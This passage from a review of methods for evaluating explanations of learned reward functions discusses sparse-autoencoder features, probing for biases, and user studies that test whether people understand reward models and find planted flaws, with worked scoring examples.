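Other methods explain a reward model through its internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents this activity as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Such an explanation is correct only if the feature affects the score and its name describes what it detects, and these two conditions need separate tests.

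*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score traces back to a small number of features. This makes it much easier to check which features a score depends on, but the features' names could still be wrong. To test the name "polite refusal", an evaluator could write new polite refusals, rude refusals and polite answers, and see which of them activate the feature.

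This kind of design can reduce accuracy. *SparseRM* (2025) found that a reward model performed poorly when it used the feature values directly as inputs, because only a few are above zero for any one response. Using more than 128 features helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

Features can also get misleading names when the texts used to find them differ in several ways. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares a language model's features on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. The high-reward pieces were also longer. A feature that is more active on them might detect good reasoning, or just length or a finished solution. Comparing pieces of similar length and completeness would help distinguish these explanations.

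*SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features in a reward model, then tests them by using them to choose which preference pairs in the training data to corrupt or clean up. If this changes the retrained model's safety more than altering randomly chosen pairs does, the features contain useful information about safety. The test would not show how much a feature contributed to the score of a particular response.

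A more direct test is to change the model's internal activity. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for biases, mainly on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. For the simpler biases, it used probes, small models trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity, and then removed the signal they found. It also tested the altered reward models on new data, RewardBench2, and reports that the correction carried over. An evaluator needs both results, because removing a signal could eliminate a bias but also damage the reward model's other judgements.

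## Testing whether people understand the reward and find its flaws

None of the tests so far needs a human reader. Wehner and colleagues did not run a user study, which Wehner calls the necessary next step. A user study can also check whether people notice that a reward function is wrong, which a network's prediction score doesn't measure.

### Why a network can't stand in for a person

The network in Emergency, the burning-building game, trained on 800 pairs. A person who spent half a minute on each would need almost seven hours to look at them all, and couldn't keep in mind the 92 numbers the network received for each pair.

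People also have expectations about what a reward function should reward, which help them where the learned function agrees with common sense and mislead them where it doesn't. For example, the function in Emergency often gives extra reward for standing on a trapped person's square. A network could learn this from examples, while a person might assume that standing there was part of a rescue.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give direct evidence that the best examples for an ideal reasoner are not the best ones for people. Their method aims to teach passengers the reward of a simulated self-driving car, which is a weighted sum of driving features such as efficiency and distance from other cars. It selects at most ten traffic situations and shows the car's optimal behaviour in each. Viewers learn little from watching the car change into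 an empty lane, because an aggressive car and a defensive one would do the same. In traffic, the aggressive car cuts in, while the defensive one brakes and merges behind.

To choose the situations, the method needs a model of how a viewer learns. It gives each possible set of weights θ a probability and updates it after every example:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

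An exact learner rules out any weights under which the car's behaviour was not the best available. People can't judge this so precisely, so Huang and colleagues also tried several approximate learners. One kind uses

P(example | θ) ∝ e^(−λd)

where d is the distance between what the car did and what it would have done with weights θ, and λ sets how strongly that distance counts. Suppose a viewer thinks the car is equally likely to be aggressive or defensive, then sees it merge behind. If λd is 0 for the defensive weights and 1 for the aggressive ones, the viewer becomes 73% sure that the car is defensive, and 88% sure after a second example of the same kind. The exact learner is certain after one, so a method designed for it would not show the second.

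In the user study, people saw examples chosen for one of these learners and then predicted what the car would do in new situations. Examples chosen for one approximate learner taught people significantly better than those chosen for the exact learner. The other approximate learners gave no clear advantage, so allowing for human error helps only if the model matches the kind of error people make. People also tended to do better when the examples covered all of the car's strategies, and the best results came from combining an approximate learner with full coverage.

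In the driving study, Huang and colleagues assumed that viewers already knew which features mattered, so the reward was easier to explain than a neural network's would be.

### Stating, choosing and demonstrating

Sanneman and Shah propose four tests of whether a person understands a reward that is a weighted sum of features. In the first, participants describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, and researchers turn each answer into a list of features and comparisons between their weights. In the second, participants choose features from a list that includes some the robot doesn't use, then assign weights. The score for both is

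items that appear in both the participant's list and the correct list / items that appear in either

Suppose an invented reward function depends on rescues and the fire extinguisher, and gives rescues more weight. The correct list has three items: the two features and the comparison between them. A participant answers that the function rewards rescues and staying close to people, and that rescues matter more. This answer also has three items. The two lists contain five distinct items, and only "rescues" is in both, so the score is 1/5.

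The score ignores how much each feature matters. Five features and the ten pairwise comparisons between them make 15 items. A participant who omits one feature also loses its four comparisons, so with everything else right they score 10 out of 15, or 0.67, whether the missing feature is trivial or dominates the reward. These two tests also need a correct list, which isn't available for a neural network, so an evaluator could use them only with a reward function built for the study.

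The third test asks participants to choose the best of several trajectories, and the score is the percentage they get right. It works for any reward function, because the correct answer is whichever trajectory the function scores highest. In the fourth, participants demonstrate the behaviour they think earns the most. With ξ* as the best possible trajectory and ξᴴ as the participant's, the score is

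1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / R(ξ*)

which simplifies to R(ξᴴ)/R(ξ*). This is a poor fit for learned rewards, because it depends on where zero happens to be. A participant who earns 8 when the maximum is 10 scores 0.8. Adding 90 points to every total in a game of fixed length changes nothing about how to play, but it raises the score to 98/100. If the best total is −10 and the participant gets −20, the score is 2, twice that of a perfect demonstration. Measuring both totals from the average for random play fixes both problems:

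(R(ξᴴ) − R_random) / (R(ξ*) − R_random)

Sanneman and Shah suggest adding the four scores together, but reporting them separately would be more informative. As they point out, someone can understand every feature and weight and still be unable to work out a good plan. A participant like this would do well on the first two tests and badly on the last, and might need examples of behaviour instead of a longer list of weights.

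They designed the tests for an experiment comparing explanations that list features and weights with explanations that show behaviour. They expected lists to work better in simple settings and behaviour to work better in complex ones. They also expected that supervising a second robot would reduce people's understanding but not change which kind of explanation worked better. The paper presents the plan but no results. Wehner describes a 2022 follow-up, Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations with Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, as measuring both comprehension and mental workload. Measuring both makes sense because a full list of weights might teach more than a short one but take more effort than a busy operator can spare. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) focuses on this conflict.

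### The study proposed for counterfactual pairs

Wehner proposes showing one group of people pairs made by MCTO, the generator that searches most thoroughly. A second group would get twice as many single trajectories, or single states with actions, each with its reward. A third could get feature attributions, which show how much each part of the input affects the reward.

Doubling the number of single trajectories gives both groups the same number of labelled examples, a control that the network experiments lacked. Splitting up MCTO's own pairs would also ensure that both groups see equally well-chosen examples. One group would see 20 pairs, and the other would see the same 40 trajectories in random order.

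Wehner suggests several ways to measure what each group has learned. In the one closest to the network's test, participants predict the reward of a new trajectory. People would find this difficult because the scale is arbitrary, so someone who knows that rescues earn the most still can't tell whether a rescue is worth 3 or 30. Showing a few labelled examples next to each question would give participants a scale, but would also teach them about the reward, so every group would need the same examples.

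Participants could also try to distinguish the reward function they studied from others. For instance, they could see two sets of rewards for the same new trajectories and choose the set that came from the function they studied. The difficulty depends on the alternative function. Almost anyone could rule out one that penalises rescues. If the alternative differs only in the value it assigns to the extinguisher, a correct choice shows that the participant learned about the extinguisher. An evaluator could use a series of these alternatives to test one piece of knowledge at a time.

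Researchers can also ask participants to rate their satisfaction and mental effort. Wehner cites two earlier studies for these ratings, including *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons, which tries to give people more informative demonstrations of a robot's behaviour. Ratings help show whether people would use an explanation, but a participant can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the reward function.

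Wehner also warns that the current display of the pairs is hard to understand. If participants learned little, the cause could be the display, the choice of pairs or the counterfactual format. A short pilot in which people describe what happened in each stretch would show whether they can follow the display.

### Predicting an agent's behaviour

Several of the studies that Wehner cites as examples to follow explain policies rather than reward functions. A policy explanation helps people predict what an agent will do, but a reward explanation should also cover behaviour that the agent would never choose. For example, a viewer could have predicted how Kalra and Brown's CartPole policies behave when started from ordinary positions without discovering that the learned reward ignored the edge of the track.

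*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), by Julius Frost and colleagues, explains policies. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe its method as generating trajectories that show how a trained agent behaves in unfamiliar states. Their own method also explains an agent's choices, but by referring to sources of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object. For each source, an extra model learns how strongly that source influences each state. The explanation then compares the agent's route with the one the user expected, for example by pointing out that the expected route passes near dangerous blue objects.

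Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested these explanations on 81 people recruited online. For each of three small grids, participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down to reach a goal. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers chose the dangerous shape after the first prediction to make that prediction wrong, so everyone began with a mistake to correct. Participants then saw the agent's actual choice, and all but one group also saw an explanation. The table shows how many participants got both remaining predictions right, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

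| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average expected reward of each route | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap of expected reward | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Someone guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so even the group without explanations had learned something from watching the agent. The only significant difference was between experiential explanations and none, and the published statistics leave some doubt about it. A chi-squared value of 4.404 is significant at the 5% level with one degree of freedom, but not with the three that the paper lists. Four people account for the gap between the top two groups. A study would need about 75 people per group to detect a real difference of that size four times out of five.

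Participants rated the experiential explanations 4.38 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 3.28 for the average rewards and 3.00 for the heatmaps. Ratings and accuracy were related, since 89% of the people who found their explanation useful got both predictions right. People who found the task easy may also have given higher ratings, so this doesn't show that a useful explanation caused the correct predictions.

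Wehner cites this work as a model for asking people to predict rewards, but its participants predicted only the agent's direction. They needed to remember only the colour of the dangerous shape, which the experiential explanation gave them directly. They didn't have to know how large the penalty was or whether anything else carried one. A reward study could use the same grids but have people predict which of two bad routes would lose more reward.

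The explanations were also not fully faithful to the agent. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the extra models' outputs directly, the result matched the agent's action 72% of the time. A test with people should include some of the mismatches, because participants who trust the explanation in those cases will make wrong predictions.

The paper's appendix also suggests a way to reduce the influence of people's expectations. It lists replacement pictures for a second game, Crafter, that turn trees into rocks, diamonds into electric torches and zombies into ducks. Alabdulkarim and colleagues don't explain the purpose, but the change would stop participants from relying on the idea that zombies are dangerous. An evaluator could replace the people in Emergency with coloured shapes for half of the participants. If explanations helped only that half, the other half could probably guess most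 of the answers without them.

### Giving better feedback afterwards

An explanation may be useful even if people can't predict rewards from it, as long as it helps them correct the function. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests this with a physical robot. Participants received explanations of what the robot had got wrong, then guided its arm by hand through new demonstrations of two tasks. The researchers learned a new reward function from these demonstrations and measured how much better it was than the previous one. They repeated the learning 100 times and used the median, because the result varied by chance.

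Explanations that described the problem in terms of features led to better rewards when the researchers combined them with "rationality weighting", which adjusts for how closely each demonstration is likely to follow the best behaviour. The result supports using the two together, but separating their effects would require applying the same weighting to demonstrations from people who received other explanations or none, and also comparing the groups without weighting.

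The explanations did not reduce participants' workload. *Robots That Know What to Ask* attributes this to the physical work, since everyone moved the same arm through the same motion the same number of times. It suggests that in practice, people would benefit by needing to give fewer demonstrations. A study could test this by letting people stop when they think the robot has learned the task, then recording the number of demonstrations and the quality of the reward.

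Some participants preferred to watch the robot carry out the behaviour that scored highest under its learned reward. One said that seeing this path made its flaws easier to identify and correct, and another found it easier to make a small change to an existing path. But it was the feature-based explanations that improved the reward, so participants' preferences would not have been a reliable way to choose between the two methods.

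### Finding flaws

Evaluators should test separately whether people can predict most rewards accurately and whether they can find serious flaws, because a person can do either without the other.

Michaud and colleagues tested their guess about the grid reward by adding and removing goal blocks by hand. A user study could let participants do the same with an editor for building situations and a button that shows the reward. Comparing participants who had only the editor with those who also had explanations would show whether the explanations led to better experiments. Wehner tried an automatic version early in the project. A program randomly added or removed objects and showed the change that affected the reward most. The researchers found the results useful but lacking in variety.

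The evidence from counterfactual pairs is informal. Wehner reports that the researchers and a few test subjects found it helpful to look at pairs and see where the learned reward function differed from the true one. This helped them notice that the learned function sometimes undervalued the extinguisher and often overvalued standing on a person. The first flaw might be repaired by demonstrating behaviour that makes the extinguisher's value clear. The thesis doesn't give the number of test subjects. There was also no comparison group, so the same people might have noticed both flaws by watching ordinary games with the rewards displayed.

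A formal test would use flaws the evaluator has planted, so that there is a correct answer. For this test, Wehner cites a 2021 paper by Matthew Olson and colleagues, which explains agents' decisions by showing altered states in which the agents would have acted differently. To plant a flaw in a reward function, the evaluator could edit it directly, for instance by adding points for standing on a person. A more realistic method is to leave certain situations out of the training data and let the flaw develop during learning, as happened with the edge of the track in CartPole. The evaluator would then have to confirm that the expected flaw had appeared.

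Some participants should study a reward function without a planted flaw, because people who know they are looking for flaws tend to report them. Suppose 14 of 20 people report a problem with the flawed function (a 70% detection rate), but so do 9 of the 20 who study the sound one (a 45% false-alarm rate). Much of the apparent success could then be general suspicion. Asking people to describe the problem before showing them a list of possible flaws would help, since a list can give the answer away. Someone who doesn't know which function each person studied should score the descriptions.

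Rare flaws are the hardest to test. If a flaw shows up in 1% of pairs, a network trained on 800 pairs will get about eight examples. A person who looks at 20 random pairs has an 18% chance of seeing one, and would need about 300 pairs for a 95% chance. A rare flaw also barely affects the average score of either a person or a network.

Suppose participant A correctly answers 95% of ordinary questions and none of those that involve the flaw, while participant B correctly answers 85% of ordinary questions and 80% of those that involve the flaw. If 1% of the questions involve the flaw, A scores 94% and B scores 85%. If half of them do, A scores 48% and B scores 83%. The evaluator should include enough questions of each kind and report the two scores separately, so that the result doesn't depend on the proportion of each.

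The explanations may also need to favour unusual cases. One option is to ask participants to predict the reward of each example before revealing it, then show them more examples like the ones they got most wrong. This would direct their attention to where the function departs from their expectations, but it can't reveal flaws in situations unlike any of the examples.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), offer a way to find some flaws without showing the rare situation. In their example, a self-driving car learns from drives in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs, and dogs never appear alone. The data fit the intended reward, which is for stopping for pedestrians or dogs, but they also fit a reward for stopping only for pedestrians with dogs. If the car learns the second reward, it may not stop for a dog on its own.

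Their method, REVEALE, looks for the fault in familiar situations and then repairs it:

1. A human tester chooses a situation from the data, such as a person with a dog, and asks for an explanation of its reward.
2. The program shows the reward and how much each feature contributed. A low contribution from the dog suggests that the car might ignore a dog without a person.
3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct contributions or chooses the better of two explanations, each from a different candidate reward function.
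4. The program discards every candidate that conflicts with the feedback, selects the most probable one left, and repeats the process until all of its explanations pass.

The tester only needs to recognise that the car is giving an unaccompanied dog too little weight, without having thought of that case in advance. An earlier workshop paper, *REVEALE*, reports that adding demonstrations or preferences did not always improve the learned reward. New data from the same source may leave out the same situations.

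The type of explanation limits which flaws a tester can find. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, one of Mahmud and colleagues' explanations shows every weight with its sign, while their saliency map shows only the sizes. With three non-zero weights, eight combinations of signs produce the same map, so a tester can't tell from it whether the function rewards or penalises a feature such as stopping for dogs.

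Mahmud and colleagues report that the method worked in five domains, but it relies on accurate feedback. It gives a probability of zero to any reward function that conflicts with the tester's answers, so one mistake can permanently eliminate the right function. Suppose the intended function has a probability of 30% and its only rival has 70%, and the tester prefers the intended function's explanation. The strict rule raises the intended function to 100%. If the program instead assumes that testers choose wrongly 10% of the time, it rises to

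0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

and later answers can still change the result. A study with planted flaws could measure how often testers actually choose wrongly, and the program could use that rate in place of the assumed 10%.
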